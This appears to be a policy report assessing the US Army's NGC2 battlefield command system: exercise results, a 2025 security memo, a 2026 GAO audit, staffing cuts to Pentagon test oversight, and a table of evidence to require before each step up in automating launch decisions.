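Project Convergence Capstone 6, the last and largest exercise, took place at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. It lasted 10 days and involved about 10,000 participants and 90 technologies, according to Army Times' *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (2026). On 29 July the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale across the force. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized" in the same announcement and said his division would spend the next year refining how it used NGC2 (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026).

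Both statements can be true if "ready to scale" means ready for more units to try, but not if it means that a division can safely give up its older systems. The Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than moving too fast. He is partly right, since the old systems have faults too and soldiers can't find every problem in a laboratory. But his argument is stronger for a shared map than for software that helps choose targets.

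DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on a reporter's four days at the exercise, says that soldiers liked the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI applications. They also described overheated equipment, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that didn't show all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Spare antennas would not have helped much, because they would have been exposed to the same heat. Officials said they might drop some components but didn't name them.

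### The security memo and the Army's reply

On 5 September 2025, as the Ivy Sting series was starting, Gabriele Chiulli of the Army's chief information office signed a memo that rated the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk". The Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), quotes the memo as saying, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. ExecutiveGov reported that Chiulli also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

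Besides threatening secrecy, these flaws could let an intruder change a position or a label without leaving a record. That could cause a wrong action, and investigators would have trouble telling the tampering from a software error.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, replied that the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot and said the concerns had already been addressed. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Even if that is true, the whole system could still be insecure.

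Assessments of prototypes are meant to find such problems, so the memo doesn't show that NGC2 is insecure today. Officials said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that by August 2026 cybersecurity teams were scanning new software continuously, and each application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use. Those steps address the complaint about unassessed applications. But a code scan can't show whether the system now limits what each user sees, and no follow-up assessment of that seems to be public. An assessor should ask for one, and also log in as a junior user and try to open something that user isn't allowed to see.

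### The August 2026 audit and later news

The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of the 2032 budget year. GAO found in August that the Army had no detailed schedule showing which units would receive it each year, and no estimate of the program's lifetime cost. Officials put the cost of equipping the 4th Division at more than $1 billion. If the other divisions cost about the same, the total would exceed $11 billion, not counting the corps headquarters, maintenance and replacements. Army officials said they preferred to wait for prototype results before estimating long-term costs. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to draw up a schedule and a cost estimate.

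The missing documents also affect testing. Deliveries will take six years, so divisions will have different versions, and testers need the schedule to know which versions have to work together. If the cost estimate included no money for retesting, it would be tempting to skip the retests.

The news since August is mostly about contracts and delivery. On 30 September Anduril received a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to keep refining the data layer, and in October the Army hired nine companies to write applications for it (Military Times, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026). Each application is another change to test. The Army has begun delivering the software to I Corps, its headquarters for forces in the Pacific region. Anduril expects to finish equipping the corps by the end of 2027 but said there was no "locked plan" for later divisions (Defense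 Daily, *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army's I Corps*, 2026). The head of the formation that fields NGC2 said on 21 October that the timing depended on available resources (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026).

According to a Wall Street Journal account of the July exercise, relayed in Polish by GeekWeek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, temperatures reached about 43°C, hills and interference cut links to drones, and soldiers had to step in to control machines that were supposed to be autonomous. The Army does not seem to have published a full evaluation of the exercise. The public record shows that NGC2 can run at the scale of a division and that soldiers consider it faster, but it does not include a rate of wrong or missed actions, which an assessor would need before letting the system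 do more by itself.

### The Pentagon's independent testing office

The Army's testers belong to the service that is buying the system. Congress created a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee such tests across the Pentagon. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop any work not required by law. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The land warfare group went from 19 posts to 5, while the cyber group recovered to 9 of its original 10. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

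Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported a larger cut, about 74 percent of the staff, perhaps because it counted other employees too. The Pentagon said the reorganisation would save money and remove duplicated work. But Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that because of the cuts, weapons were reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness and survivability. GAO (2026) reported that some of the office's staff also worried that the services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid certain tests. The Army uses that route for some NGC2 hardware.

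Outsiders can now check less of this work. By August 2026 the office had restricted its public reports, including old ones, to people with a Pentagon access card. An official said that enemies could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable for technical details but a poor reason to withhold every summary. Two members of Congress demanded an explanation. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has put copies of the older reports online.

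The office in charge of the Pentagon's rules on responsible AI is also short of staff. It had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Someone assessing a new system therefore can't assume that anyone else in the Pentagon has already checked it.

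### Evidence to demand before each increase in automation

A good record at one level of automation doesn't by itself justify moving to a higher one. Suppose the base's system has recommended 500 launches in exercises, and every launch that followed was correct. If the officer rejected 12 of the recommendations because they were wrong, the system's own error rate was 2.4 percent. If the base then let the system fire without her approval, each wrong recommendation would lead to a launch if she failed to object. The log therefore has to record what the software recommended before anyone reviewed it.

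| Proposed increase | Evidence to demand first |
|---|---|
| From showing tracks to labelling them | Error rates for each kind of object and condition, and a log of false alarms with their causes |
| From labelling to recommending a launch | About 3,000 independent trials on harmless objects without a wrong recommendation, and 59 planted errors without the officer approving one |
| From approval to firing unless the officer objects | The same error rate without her help, shown separately under jamming and against decoys, and proof that the abort key and expiry times work with links cut |
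| To more launchers, a larger area or a longer period | Records from limited use, and a simulated exchange with another automated system in which the force does not grow |
| To a new model or software version | A replay of old cases, trials on cases the supplier has not seen, and a timed return to the old version |

For each row, the assessor should get the raw results as well as a summary, and should be told how many trials the testers ran, on which version, under what conditions, and which trials they left out. Someone whose budget and promotion don't depend on the programme should choose the hidden cases and the opposing team. If the evidence covers only clear weather and working links, the approval should cover only those conditions, and the console should alert the officer when they no longer hold.

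Before the system enters service, the commander should also decide what result would send it back to a lower level, because that rule is much harder to agree on once a crew has come to depend on the system. At the base, a sensible rule would be to send it back after a single unexplained recommendation to fire at an airliner.
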